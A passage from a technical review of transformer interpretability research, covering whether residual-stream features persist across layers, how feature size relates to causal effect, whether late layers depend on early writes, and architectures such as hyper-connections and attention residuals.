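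Demou and colleagues found that crosscoder features relying on one or two layers were mostly surface patterns such as digits and punctuation, while those drawing on many layers picked out concepts such as US states or words with negative emotion. This is compatible with the previous finding, though it seems to contradict it. If a surface pattern is visible in every layer, a crosscoder can identify it from any one of them. A concept that builds up gradually may be faint in each layer, so the crosscoder has to combine several to detect it. Reliance on many layers may therefore reflect weak evidence in each layer as much as long storage.

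These studies report no comparable figures for topic, syntax or position. Lawson and colleagues expect early layers to represent mainly the token and its position, and later layers to represent more of the surrounding context. If so, position features should fade, while topic features should appear later and persist. A topic could also seem to persist because attention copies it again at every layer from earlier tokens, in which case it would be stored in those tokens' streams.

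### Neurons that write in a fixed basis

The clearest evidence against drift comes from individual neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used the Jacobian lens to interpret each MLP neuron by its output vector, the one direction along which it writes to the stream, instead of by what makes it fire. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, one neuron in layer 28 adds "John" both when the answer is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel.

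One study tested whether the meaning of a neuron's output vector depends on its layer by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. It found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, and concluded that neurons write in an approximately fixed basis. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) applies this idea by treating a neuron's output vector as a ready-made steering vector.

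This experiment addresses the third kind of persistence, sameness of effect, which comparisons between dictionaries leave untouched. How much it shows depends on what the skipped layers do. Let J_l be the derivative of the final stream with respect to the stream at depth l, and suppose a researcher moves a small write w from depth l to a later depth m. For a single token, the final stream changes by approximately

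$$(J_m - J_l)\,w \approx -\,J_m \sum_{k=l+1}^{m} G_k\, w,$$

where G_k w is sublayer k's response to w. The only thing lost is the response of the sublayers that no longer receive the write. If they would have ignored it, the move is harmless, whatever those sublayers do with other vectors. A write that acts directly on the next-token scores is an extreme case, because addition delivers it to the last layer unchanged from any starting point.

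If moving a neuron's output to another layer does no harm, the layers may share a basis, or the vector may pass through them unread. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could choose neurons whose outputs the next few layers clearly use, such as a neuron that supplies an intermediate result. They could then move the output to a depth where different components read it and check whether those components use it for the same purpose.

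### How drift and a fixed basis can both hold

Two papers cite Lawson and colleagues for opposite conclusions. Shone and Dunlap cite the study as evidence that representations change from layer to layer, while Demou and colleagues cite it as showing that features keep nearly identical directions across many consecutive layers. Both readings have some basis, since most directions recurred at several depths but most activity lasted for few layers. The wider disagreement over whether features drift or keep a fixed basis may be just as superficial.

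A feature can seem to change between layers because dictionaries do not divide content in a unique way. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) shows that two dictionaries can disagree even when their training data are identical. Suppose that, at two consecutive layers, the stream contains u + v whenever "John" means the apostle and u − v whenever it means anyone else, where u and v have equal length and are at right angles. The first layer's dictionary might have a single "John" feature along u, while the next layer's has two, along u + v and u − v. Each of the two has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the original feature and, if the two meanings are equally common, is active on half of the original's tokens. The feature therefore appears to change direction and become less active, even though the stream stays the same.

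A low match rate between layers can't show how much features drift unless it is compared with a baseline from within one layer. If two dictionaries trained on layer 10 from different random starting points match only partly, a partial match between layers 10 and 11 may only reflect the instability of dictionary training.

A feature's direction can also change because writes accumulate. Several layers may write related vectors about the same subject, each with a fixed direction and meaning, and a dictionary tends to represent the combination as a single feature. Suppose the first write has length 1 and each later layer adds a related vector of length 0.5, at right angles to the rest. The cosine between the combination and the original write is 0.89 after one further layer, 0.71 after four and 0.50 after twelve. By then the feature has turned by 60 degrees, even though every neuron has written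 in a fixed basis and the first write is still there at full length. A component that reads the original direction would still read the same value, apart from the effect of normalisation.

The cosine similarity between two vectors also doesn't determine whether later layers respond to them similarly. If u and v are orthogonal, a layer that reads only along u responds identically to u + v and u − v, even when v is large enough to make their cosine similarity low. A layer that reads only along v responds to them in opposite ways, even when u is large enough to make their cosine similarity close to 1.

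These explanations don't account for all of the drift. The break after the first layer is too large to be easily explained by differences in splitting, since the same kind of dictionary finds far more matches a few layers later. Shone and Dunlap write "most layers" in their summary, which leaves room for such an exception. The lens vectors in Claude, which don't depend on a dictionary, also change direction through the early workspace layers. The evidence best fits a basis that changes sharply at the start and slowly afterwards, in which individual writes keep their meaning while the mixture they belong to keeps changing.

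### Carried along or renewed

A high cosine, frequent co-activation and a successful reconstruction of one layer from another can all occur just because addition carries forward what an earlier layer wrote. Balagansky and colleagues, for example, approximate the stream at one layer by decoding the previous layer's features with the later layer's dictionary. This would work well for any layer that changed the stream little, so the approximation's error needs to be compared with the error from copying the previous stream.

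This problem is greatest for single-token features. Each token's residual stream starts as that token's embedding, and Cho and colleagues found that the directions of single-token features have an average cosine of 0.67 with the matching embeddings, compared with 0.39 for other features. The features that persist most clearly were therefore in the stream before any layer wrote to it. They may persist because the network maintains a record of the token, or only because nothing has removed them.

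Summing the later writes along the feature's direction gives a partial answer. Suppose a feature has a magnitude of 10 at layer 10 and 12 at layer 20, in a stream that grows by 4.5% per layer. Later sublayers have added 2, which renews the feature somewhat. But the stream is now 1.55 times as long, so they would have had to add 5.5 to keep the feature's share constant. Its share has fallen by 23% even though its magnitude has grown.

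The sum alone does not show why later sublayers wrote in that direction. Three interventions would:

- Add a vector of the same length that belongs to a different token, and follow it through the same layers. A feature is receiving special treatment only if it outlasts this control.
- Double the feature at one layer. If later sublayers renew it by reading it, their additions should grow too. If they write it for some other reason, such as evidence from earlier tokens, the additions should stay about the same.
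- Delete the feature just after it appears. If it returns, the network has a second source for it and does not depend on the stored copy.

Dam and Gopalakrishnan's control with another token's output and Patrawala and colleagues' doubling test are versions of the first two. However, both concern removal and cover the outputs of whole layers, not individual features. Cho and colleagues ran a partial version of the third when they removed a token's feature and checked whether the token regained its former rank. With one family of dictionaries, the token returned to within a factor of two of that rank in 96% to 98% of cases. The damage was more lasting with other dictionaries. A quick recovery could mean that later layers renewed the feature, or that the dictionary's direction had captured only part of it.

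None of the dictionary studies discussed here follows a feature's magnitude sublayer by sublayer or compares its lifetime with that of an inserted control vector. The comparison would take little compute on open models with published dictionaries. Without it, the effect of addition on the reported lifetimes can't be separated from anything the trained network does to keep a feature in place.

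## Does a feature's size predict what it does?

How much a later component responds to a feature depends on the feature's share of the stream and on how sensitive the component is to the feature's direction. To a first approximation,

$$\text{effect}(\phi) \approx \text{gain}(\phi) \times \text{share}(\phi),$$

where the gain is the response per unit of share. In the invented stream with directions A, B and C, C had a fifth of B's magnitude but 40 times its gain, so it mattered eight times as much.

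A feature's size would predict its causal role well if all features had similar gains, or if training made the features with the highest gains the largest. Neither is true of massive activations, because the model hardly uses their variation. For ordinary features, the answer has to come from experiments that separate size from direction.

### One concept, split in two

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports the most direct test, which divides the vector for a single concept into a small part and a large one. The Anthropic researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a concept, recorded the stream just before the reply, and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They approximated the result as closely as possible with a combination of 16 lens vectors. This combination, the J-space component, held a median of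 6% to 7% of the concept vector's variance, and the remainder held about 93%. Because variance is proportional to the square of length, a concept vector of length 10 has a J-space component of length about 2.5 and a remainder of length about 9.7.

In a naming test, the model had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers replaced one part of the chosen item's vector with the same part of another item's vector. They counted a success if the new item moved from outside the model's ten most likely outputs into the top five.

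For a reasoning test, they used 90 two-hop prompts, each with an unstated intermediate such as China. They built the vector for each intermediate without the lens, by averaging the stream over prompts that implied the same intermediate through different clues and asked different questions about it. They then subtracted the average over all intermediates. The best combination of 25 lens vectors typically explained 10% to 15% of the variance. A swap succeeded only if the answer that fitted the replacement became the model's first choice.

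| What the researchers swapped | Success in naming | Success in two-hop reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space clamped | 0% | 6% |

Clamping means holding the relevant lens coordinates at the values they had in the normal run. Later layers then cannot use the altered remainder to write the new concept into the J-space.

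In the naming test, the researchers rescaled every change to the same length. Otherwise, a change to the remainder would have been almost four times as long as a change to the J-space component, and the comparison would have mixed size with direction. Rescaling isolates the gain but removes the remainder's size advantage, so the test alone does not show which part matters more in ordinary operation. If the J-space component had only twice the remainder's gain, the remainder would still have the larger effect at its natural size.

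Another experiment largely rules this out for verbal reports. The researchers told the model that a thought might have been implanted in its activations, added either the J-space component of a concept vector or the remainder to the stream over the user's message, and asked what it detected. At the best strength for each, the J-space component produced a correct report nearly as often as the lens vectors did. The remainder rarely produced one, even at several times the strength.

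### How much the method builds in

The large gap in the naming test follows partly from how lens vectors are defined. They are directions that dispose the model to say particular words, so a component made from them should be good at making the model name a concept, and the remainder left after removing them should be bad at it.

The reasoning test depends less on how a lens vector is defined. Swapping China for France has to change a different word, such as the name of a capital or a currency, and the definition does not guarantee that the layers that look up capitals will use the vector. Some of the effect could still follow from the definition, because a country's lens vector might also promote words that often follow the country's name. This is unlikely to be the main explanation, because intermediate swaps take effect earlier in the network than answer swaps.

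The J-space component's advantage is smaller when the definition helps it less. It succeeded about twelve times as often as the remainder in the naming test and about twice as often in the reasoning test. The tests used different criteria for success, so these ratios are only roughly comparable. The gap in reasoning is still much larger than chance would explain, since with 90 prompts the margin of error on each success rate is about ten percentage points.

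The remainder's 28% is too high to ignore, so the strength of the case for the J-space depends on the clamp. The researchers conclude that the remainder mostly works by leading later layers to write the new concept into the J-space. But clamping also holds the original concept in place, so the model has France in the remainder and China in the J-space. The drop to 6% may show only that the J-space prevails when the two conflict. On either reading, the smaller component decides the answer, as the second view predicted. That view would have been refuted if the remainder had redirected reasoning just as well under the clamp.

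### How a small component can have a large effect

One way for a small component to have a large effect is for later layers to amplify it. The Anthropic researchers measured this for the MLP in the next layer. They fed it a vector v of length one and compared the length of its output with the typical output for random vectors r of length one:

$$\text{MLP gain}(v) = \frac{\lVert \mathrm{MLP}_{l+1}(v) \rVert}{\mathrm{median}_r \lVert \mathrm{MLP}_{l+1}(r) \rVert}.$$

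Lens vectors had a gain of about 1 before the workspace layers, which rose to roughly 10 within them and fell again near the output. The researchers also tested the output directions of MLP neurons in the preceding layer, which are a better control than random vectors because the model writes along them. Their gain stayed near 1 throughout.

Features from sparse autoencoders gave a similar result. The researchers sorted them by how closely their directions lined up with the J-space. The closest 1% had the highest gain, while the bottom half had about the same gain as random directions. In the early workspace layers, the closest features had even higher gains than the lens vectors, so the lens vectors probably only approximate the directions that the model amplifies most.

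A gain of 10 on the J-space component would be enough to make it contribute more to the response than the larger remainder. For the concept vector of length 10, the J-space component would contribute 2.5 × 10 = 25 units of response, and the remainder, with a gain of 1, would contribute 9.7.

This calculation assumes that the MLP responds to each part in proportion to its length, which real MLPs do not. The researchers fed in each direction by itself, but in a normal forward pass a lens vector is only a small part of the residual stream. Because a gated MLP's output can grow with the square of its input, a direction with a tenth of the share could produce a hundredth of the response. The researchers describe the measure as a first approximation. It also measures only the length of the MLP's output, and a long output may be useless. The evidence that the amplified content matters comes from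 the swaps, and the gain is a plausible mechanism.

### Evidence that larger components matter more

Some results do link a feature's size to its causal role. In the test that applied the same swap to many questions, success depended on what the Anthropic researchers call workspace loading. This is the cosine between the stream and a word's lens vector in the unmodified run, averaged over the positions of the word and of the answer. Apart from its sign, it equals the feature's share. Countries had the highest loading and were the easiest to swap, while number words had the lowest and swapped poorly.

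This is weaker evidence that size matters than it seems. If the replacement word is absent at first, the length of the change a swap makes is proportional to the original word's lens coordinate. Swapping out a country with a coordinate of 10 therefore makes a change about five times as large as swapping out a number with a coordinate of 2. Some swaps probably failed because the change was too small, since more succeeded at double strength.

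Low loading may also mean that the lens vector points the wrong way, as it may for number words. Researchers could separate this from a real effect of size by applying a change of the same length for every word, using vectors that do not depend on the lens.

In eight models of up to about two billion parameters, Kaneko and colleagues passed the stream at one layer through their dictionary and set the one, two, four or eight most active features to zero. Each feature's writing vector had length one, so its activation equaled the length of its contribution. They then measured how much further the output probabilities moved from those of the original model, and found an average increase in KL divergence of 0.216 nats.

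Removing more of the stream should do more damage whatever it contains, so a control on GPT-2 Large compared two ablations that each changed the stream by about 14% to 15%. Removing the most active features raised the divergence by 0.229 nats, while removing other active features, matched for magnitude, raised it by 0.151. The most active features did about 50% more damage for the same amount removed, so in terms of the formula they had a higher gain as well as a larger share. With another type of dictionary, whose training also aimed to preserve the model's output, they did 37% more damage.

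This is the best evidence here that size and importance go together, but it may result from how the dictionaries were trained. Both training methods favour features that help to predict the output, which could give the most important features large activations. With an ordinary sparse autoencoder, which learns only to reconstruct the stream, removing the most active features from GPT-2 Large raised the divergence by just 0.089 nats. Changing the dictionary therefore affected the result more than removing the most active features instead of their matched controls. The researchers also set features to zero instead of to their averages, so part of the damage may have come from losing constant content.

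### Features for single words

Cho and colleagues compared different kinds of feature of roughly the same size. They removed, one at a time, features that respond to a single word and its variants, and measured how much the model's score for that word changed. For each feature, they also removed control features from the same dictionary with average activations within a factor of two of that feature's. Across seven combinations of model and dictionary, removing the single-word features lowered the word's score significantly more than removing the controls in 178 of the 208 layers tested. The difference remained among the quarter of features with the weakest activations, so high activation does not explain it.

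However, the test favours the single-word features because it measures the score of each feature's own word. There is no reason to expect a control feature about something else to affect that score. The comparison shows that features of similar size do different things, but not that single-word features matter more to the model overall.

Most of the effects were also small. Removing a feature for a content noun lowered that noun's score by 0.06 on average, and only 13% of these features changed it by more than 0.1. Features for numbers had larger effects, with an average drop of 0.52 and 58% exceeding 0.1. Cho and colleagues describe the features as causally necessary, but in most cases removing one has a measurable effect without making the model fail.

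The effect also varied with depth. In the table, the Llama figures are simple averages of the results for individual layers.

| Model | Dictionary | Change in the word's score, first quarter of layers | Last quarter of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | −0.006 | −0.182 |
| Gemma 2 2B | GemmaScope | −0.020 | −0.262 |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | −0.070 | −0.229 |
| Gemma 3 1B | GemmaScope | −0.010 | −0.043 |
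| Llama 3.1 8B | LlamaScope | −0.76 | −0.32 |

In the Gemma models, late features affected the output much more than early ones, but early features did 4 to 16 times as much damage to the logit lens readings at the layers in between. An early feature can therefore disturb much of the model's computation and still look unimportant at the output. Llama 3.1 8B did not fit this pattern. Its largest effect was −1.83 at layer 1, and the effect shrank to −0.11 by layer 30. Llama also had a different kind of dictionary, so either the model or the dictionary could explain the difference.

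Features in later layers tend to be larger because the residual stream has a larger norm there, and they are also closer to the output. In Gemma, depth alone could produce a correlation between magnitude and effect across all layers, so a fair comparison has to use features from the same layer.

Comparisons of feature size also have to stay within one dictionary. At layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B, Cho and colleagues compared dictionaries that allowed different numbers of active features per token. Removing a single-word feature lowered its word's score by an average of 0.152 with 25 active features but only 0.036 with 100, probably because the same content was split among more features. For the word fragment "al" at layer 22, the drop was 0.38 with one dictionary and 2.72 with another. A feature's size and effect therefore depend partly on how the dictionary divides the stream.

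### What self-repair hides

Self-repair can make an important feature look unimportant after an ablation. *The Hydra Effect*, which gave this behaviour its best-known name, found that when researchers removed one attention layer from a language model, a later attention layer often contributed more to the same answer. Late MLPs, which normally lowered the score of the most likely token, also lowered it less.

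The change in the MLPs can happen without a backup, in which a second component starts doing work it was not doing before. Suppose an attention head adds 0.5 to the right answer's score, and a later neuron that reads what the head wrote normally subtracts 0.2. Removing the head removes both contributions, so the score falls by 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure and found small sets of neurons that behave this way. The measured drop of 0.3 understates what the head wrote but fairly measures the head's net contribution.

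Normalisation repairs large features more than small ones. If a feature with share s is at right angles to the rest of the stream, removing it multiplies everything else that the next sublayer receives by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - s^2}}.$$

Ablating a feature with a share of 0.5 makes everything else grow by about 15%, compared with only 0.5% for a share of 0.1. If the rest of the stream supports the same answer, this growth makes up for part of the loss. Ablation may therefore understate the importance of large features in particular. In an extreme case, a feature that contributes 10 but has 80% of its effect repaired would look the same as one that contributes 2 with no repair. A weak correlation between size and ablation effect therefore does not show that size is irrelevant.

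Kaneko and colleagues and Cho and colleagues ablated features at a single layer, which lets all the later layers compensate. The broad J-space ablation leaves less room for this because it deletes the most active lens directions again at each layer it covers. Clamping also blocks one route for repair. Swaps replace the original content with plausible content, so they are less likely to trigger a backup that responds to missing information, but they can still fail if there is a second copy of the original elsewhere.

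Using LlamaScope dictionaries, Cho and colleagues found that a word's rank recovered quickly. This resembles self-repair but is not, because they read the rank from the same layer, before any later component had run. A high recovery rate therefore means that the rest of the stream still contained the word, probably because the feature had captured only part of its representation.

### Between features and within one feature

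Changing a feature's size is different from changing the length of the whole residual stream vector. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compared changing this vector's length with rotating it so that it moved the same distance. The study used Pythia-410M, where the vector's typical length is 15 to 25. At a distance of 1, rotation raised the model's loss 42.9 times as much as changing the length did. At distances of 10 or more, where both changes did severe damage, the ratio averaged 1.69.

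Normalisation explains much of this, since it removes a change in the stream's overall length before the next sublayer. Changing one feature still has an effect because it also changes the stream's direction, which normalisation preserves. If a stream has the components (3, 4), doubling the first gives (6, 4), and the stream's angle to the first axis falls from 53 to 34 degrees. The fact that stretching the whole stream does little harm is therefore no evidence that the magnitude of individual features is unimportant. In the same study, stretching the stream harmed the model's ability to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones more than turning it did, which normalisation does not obviously explain.

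Within a single feature, size does seem to matter. Doubling the strength of a swap along the same lens vectors made it succeed more often. Cho and colleagues' comparison by activation strength also suggests this, although it involves different features of one kind. On a scale where 0 means no difference from the controls and 1 means that the single-word feature always did more damage, scores rose from 0.27–0.43 in the weakest quarter to 0.69–0.83 in the strongest. But even within one feature, size is not sufficient. "Spanish" appeared in the lens readout about equally often whether the model was naming the passage's language or continuing the passage, but swapping it changed only the naming.

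Size is a poor guide to which of two features affects the output more, because differences in gain can outweigh differences in magnitude. The clearest case is the two-hop test, in which 10% to 15% of the variance redirected the answer twice as often as all the rest. This counts against the first view's prediction that, as a general rule, removing a large feature should change the output more than removing a small one. Larger features may still tend to matter more among ordinary features at one layer, as Kaneko and colleagues' control suggests. To test this, researchers could train a dictionary only to reconstruct the stream, replace each feature in turn with its average value, and compare the effects with the features' natural sizes. They would also need to repeat the ablation at later layers, so that self-repair did not hide the importance of the largest features.

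## Do later layers depend on what early layers wrote?

Keeping a feature in the stream for many layers is useful only if a later layer reads it. The swaps in Claude showed later layers using earlier results, but over short distances. In Opus 4.5, replacing 21 stopped working once the model had computed 42, less than a tenth of the network later. To look for longer dependence, researchers have removed single layers and measured the effect on later ones. They have also built models in which late layers can access early outputs more easily, which should help if the plain stream makes those outputs hard to recover.

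### Skipping a layer

Csordás and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 70B on a prompt, then ran it again with one layer skipped. For every later layer l, they measured how much its own output changed:

$$\text{change}_l = \frac{\lVert \delta_l - \bar\delta_l \rVert}{\lVert \delta_l \rVert},$$

where δ_l is what the whole layer normally writes and δ̄_l is what it writes after the skip. They took the largest value over all tokens and ten school mathematics problems, because a late layer might need an early one only occasionally.

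Skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed the later layers' outputs a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less but affected the final prediction about as much. Layers in the second half therefore seem to adjust the prediction largely independently of one another. Skipping a second-half layer only at earlier tokens had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top.

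*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models of protein sequences, where skipping early layers usually disturbed the layers after them more than skipping later layers did. ESM3 was an exception, since skipping layers in its first half had relatively little effect.

Skipping an early layer can have a large effect on a late layer even if the late layer doesn't read the early one's output directly. Skipping layer 5 changes layer 6, which changes layer 7, and so on, so the effect could reach layer 60 even if nothing layer 5 wrote were still in the residual stream. Csordás and colleagues therefore also subtracted one layer's output from the input of a single later layer, without letting the change spread. This is close to the best test of whether the residual stream stores what layers write or whether layers keep revising it. For effects on later tokens, they found strong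 direct links between scattered pairs of layers that were not always close together.

Some late layers thus seem to respond directly to much earlier writes, but such links are sparse. The measure counts any change in a layer's output, including changes that occur because normalisation scales up the rest of the stream when a write is removed. A control that removed unrelated content of the same magnitude would show how much of the effect comes from reading the write itself.

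### Do harder problems use more layers?

If later layers build on earlier results, problems with more steps should make more use of late layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score,

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l},$$

where e_l is the average effect of skipping layer l on later layers at later tokens. The score rises when late layers matter more. It did not rise with the number of steps in questions from MQuAKE, a set of multi-hop factual questions, or with the difficulty of competition mathematics problems. The researchers used 20 examples at each level.

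Csordás and colleagues also replaced the residual stream at one token and layer with an average, to find out through how many layers each token's information still mattered. In an arithmetic problem given to Llama 3.1 8B, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of the network. Numbers needed only in later steps of the problem stopped mattering no later than the others, so the researchers concluded that the model was not combining intermediate results in sequence.

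The depth score is too coarse to support that conclusion in general. If all 80 layers of a model had equal effects, the score would be 40.5. If a harder problem then doubled the effects of layers 60 and 61, the score would rise only to 41.0, and a test with 20 examples could easily fail to detect the difference. The ordered arithmetic in Opus 4.5 also shows that at least one newer model combines results in sequence, well into the second half of the network.

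Training seems to affect whether a model uses deeper layers for later steps of a problem. Small transformers that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on mathematics did this, and the effect was stronger when training did not include predicting the text of the question. Fine-tuning a Llama model on the same kind of problem mostly did not produce this pattern.

### Facts that arrive too late

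Information in a forward pass moves only towards later layers. A layer can read what earlier layers wrote at the current token and, through attention, at previous tokens. Each layer also has its own weights, so knowledge stored in layer 10's weights can act only on what the stream contains at that layer.

Suppose a model has to name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". If it identifies John Lennon at layer 20, but only layer 10 can look up his spouse, the residual stream contains "John Lennon" but no later layer can use it to find his spouse. Layer 10 can't use it at the next token either, because it has no access to what layer 20 wrote at the previous one. The result can reach the early layers only if the model outputs it as text, which then becomes part of the input.

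In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for this failure in six models from the LLaMA 2, LLaMA 3 and Pythia families. They left out questions that a model could answer without the song's name or without the word "performer", since those do not require both steps. To see what a stream vector represented, they copied it into a separate prompt that led the model to name and describe an entity. The table gives the average layer at which each entity first became readable, on questions the model answered correctly.

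| Model | Layers | Lennon, at the song's name | Lennon, at the last token | Ono, at the last token | Failures that back-patching could fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 15.3 | 16.2 | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 18.2 | 16.9 | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 35.2 | 30.7 | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 11.4 | 14.1 | 56% |
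| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 12.2 | 13.5 | 62% |

The intermediate entity became readable at the song's name about four to nine layers before the answer became readable at the last token, which suggests a moderate delay between writing a result and using it. In LLaMA 3 70B, both steps were usually complete before the middle of the network, so the weak links among late layers do not rule out two-step reasoning.

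The order at the last token is less clear. In three of the six models, the answer became readable there, on average, before the intermediate entity did. The two averages cover different sets of questions, because the method decoded each entity only some of the time. Still, the models may not always bring "John Lennon" to the last token before finding "Yoko Ono".

The last column comes from a method called back-patching. Biran and colleagues took questions that a model got wrong even though it answered correctly about each of the two facts separately. They copied the last token's stream from a later layer into an earlier one and ran the rest of the network again, so the earlier layers could use the result. Across both token positions tested, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer in 32% to 66% of the failures.

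This success rate is an upper limit on how often late arrival caused the failure. Biran and colleagues counted a success if any pair of a later and an earlier layer worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs. Some changes to the stream may produce the right answer by luck. Where back-patching works for the proposed reason, though, the stream had retained what the model needed, but no later layer could use it.

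Newer models have the same one-way limit, but they can avoid some failures by learning a fact in both early and late layers. The swaps in Claude suggest that Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 also resolve the two steps in order. The tests on Qwen 3.6 27B don't show whether it used two steps at all.

### A larger store

Changes to the architecture can test whether the plain stream limits what later layers use. *Residual Matrix Transformers* replaces the vector at each token with a matrix X. To store a vector v, a component pairs it with a learned key w and adds their outer product, wvᵀ, to the matrix. To retrieve something, a component multiplies the matrix by a learned key r of its own. After several writes,

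$$X = \sum_p w_p v_p^{\top}, \qquad r^{\top}X = \sum_p (r \cdot w_p)\, v_p^{\top}.$$

If r matches one key and is at right angles to all the others, the component retrieves exactly one stored vector. Overlapping keys cause interference. For example, with keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), reading with the first returns v_1 + 0.6v_2. Longer keys allow more items to be stored with little overlap, without changing the size of the vectors that the layers compute with.

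Each attention head reads its inputs with three keys and writes its result with a fourth. An MLP retrieves several vectors, joins them into one, computes as usual, then splits its output and stores each piece under a separate key. Doubling the size of the store adds less than 1% to the model's parameters and computation, whereas in an ordinary transformer of the same shape it doubles the parameters and adds about 94% to the computation.

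The largest comparison was between an ordinary model with 405 million parameters and a matrix model with 305 million parameters and a residual stream four times as large. The matrix model reached the same training loss with 58% fewer floating-point operations and 41% fewer training tokens, but took 4% longer to train because each step was slower. Part of the reduction in parameters comes from replacing attention's large weight matrices with short keys, rather than from the larger stream.

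With streams of equal size, the two designs had almost the same loss (3.42 and 3.43), so the keys gave little advantage by themselves. But among matrix models that were otherwise nearly identical, loss fell with every increase in stream size, from 384 numbers to 4,096. This does not show how long information stays in the extra space, which could also help neighbouring layers communicate.

### Parallel streams

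Hyper-connections keep several parallel copies of the residual stream, with learned weights for reading, writing and mixing. In *Hyper-Connections*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained one-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. The ordinary model had a loss of 2.811 on one set of test texts. Using learned weights with only one stream made the loss slightly worse, at 2.819, but it fell to 2.802 with two streams, 2.781 with four and 2.778 with eight. In a larger model, four streams made training 1.8 times faster.

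The mixing can make training unstable, because content passes through one mixing matrix after another. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, found that the combined matrices in a 27-billion-parameter model could amplify a signal about 3,000-fold. In their constrained version, which *DeepSeek-V4* uses, each mixing matrix has non-negative entries, and its rows and columns each sum to one. Products of such matrices do too, and the largest amplification fell to about 1.6.

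With four streams, the constrained model's final loss was 0.021 lower than the ordinary model's, and training took 6.7% longer. The constrained model scored 51.0 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, compared with 43.8 for the ordinary model, and 53.8 on GSM8K, compared with 46.7. The gain on trivia questions was smaller, from 54.3 to 57.6.

These gains can come from more flexible connections, even when the stream's total size stays the same. In *Frac-Connections*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided an ordinary stream into parts instead of adding copies, and their models still clearly outperformed those with a plain stream.

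*Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov, June 2026) reported that models may hardly use the extra streams. It mainly studied small models with four streams and the mixing method from *mHC-lite* (Yang and Gao, 2026), which makes the rows and columns of the mixing matrix sum to exactly one. After the early layers, a single stream supplied most of each layer's input and received most of its output. That stream's vector also grew much longer than the others, and the stream contained most of the features that a crosscoder found.

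The four streams begin as identical copies, so nothing assigns them different roles. Alimaskina and colleagues suggest that a stream that receives slightly more content early on grows longer, contributes more to the next layer's input and then receives more content again. Giving each copy a slightly different, learned scaling at the start reduced the imbalance and lowered perplexity on held-out text from the training source by 0.2 to 1.8 in all four models tested.

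The streams also exchanged little content after the early layers. This is compatible with a good memory, because strong mixing would erase the differences between streams. If each of two streams took 10% of its content from the other at every step, the difference between them would fall to 11% after ten steps. Mixing must stay low to keep items apart, but layers must also use more than one stream, and in these models they mostly did not.

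When the researchers turned off mixing in all but every sixth position, perplexity on the same held-out text barely changed, going from 26.22 to 25.93 in the medium model and from 24.51 to 24.54 in the large one. On a different collection of web text, the large model's perplexity rose from 50.95 to 55.15, so the mixing they turned off may have had some use.

Xie and colleagues, by contrast, attributed most of the benefit of hyper-connections to mixing. In their test, mixing alone lowered the loss by 0.022, and adding adjustable reading and writing brought the total reduction to 0.027. But they always added mixing first, so the 0.022 includes any gain that the other parts could also have produced. DeepSeek's models were also much larger and may not collapse in the same way.

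### Looking up earlier outputs

Attention residuals give late layers the most direct access to early writes. In the version by Chen and colleagues, the input to sublayer l is a weighted average of the earlier outputs:

$$h_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{i \to l}\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_{i \to l} = \frac{\exp\big(w_l \cdot \mathrm{Norm}(v_i)\big)}{\sum_{j=0}^{l-1} \exp\big(w_l \cdot \mathrm{Norm}(v_j)\big)}.$$

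Here v_0 is the token's embedding, v_i is the output of sublayer i, and w_l is a learned vector that determines which kinds of output sublayer l weights most heavily. w_l is the same for every text, but the outputs differ, so the weights can change from token to token.

The normalisation inside the exponential prevents an output from getting a high weight just because it has a large norm. Removing the normalisation raised the loss from 1.737 to 1.743, so models did slightly better when the weights depended on an output's direction and not its norm. An output with a larger norm still contributes more at the same weight.

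Chen and colleagues compared several kinds of access in a model with 32 sublayers.

| What each sublayer can use | Loss |
|---|---|
| The plain sum | 1.766 |
| All earlier outputs, with fixed weights (an earlier method called DenseFormer) | 1.767 |
| The last eight outputs and the embedding | 1.764 |
| All earlier outputs, with learned weights that ignore the text | 1.749 |
| Several streams with constrained mixing | 1.747 |
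| All earlier outputs, in groups of four | 1.746 |
| All earlier outputs, with weights that depend on their content | 1.737 |

The model in the third row loses direct access to each output except the embedding after eight sublayers, yet it did as well as the plain stream, which keeps every write in the sum. Direct access to old writes through the plain sum therefore seems to be worth little, or at least no more than the ability to choose among recent ones. When the model could also choose among older outputs, the loss fell by a further 0.027, so older outputs contain something useful that is hard to use through the plain sum.

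Retrieval by content does not explain all of the improvement over the plain stream, since more than half of it remained when the learned weights did not depend on the text. It is also unclear why that version helped when DenseFormer, which uses fixed weights too, did not.

The learned weights show which depths the sublayers used. Most sublayers gave the greatest weight to the output immediately before them. The embedding kept some weight throughout the network, especially in the inputs to attention, while MLPs relied more on recent outputs. A few sublayers also gave weight to much earlier outputs. These weights are averages over tokens, so they could hide cases where a distant output matters for only a few tokens.

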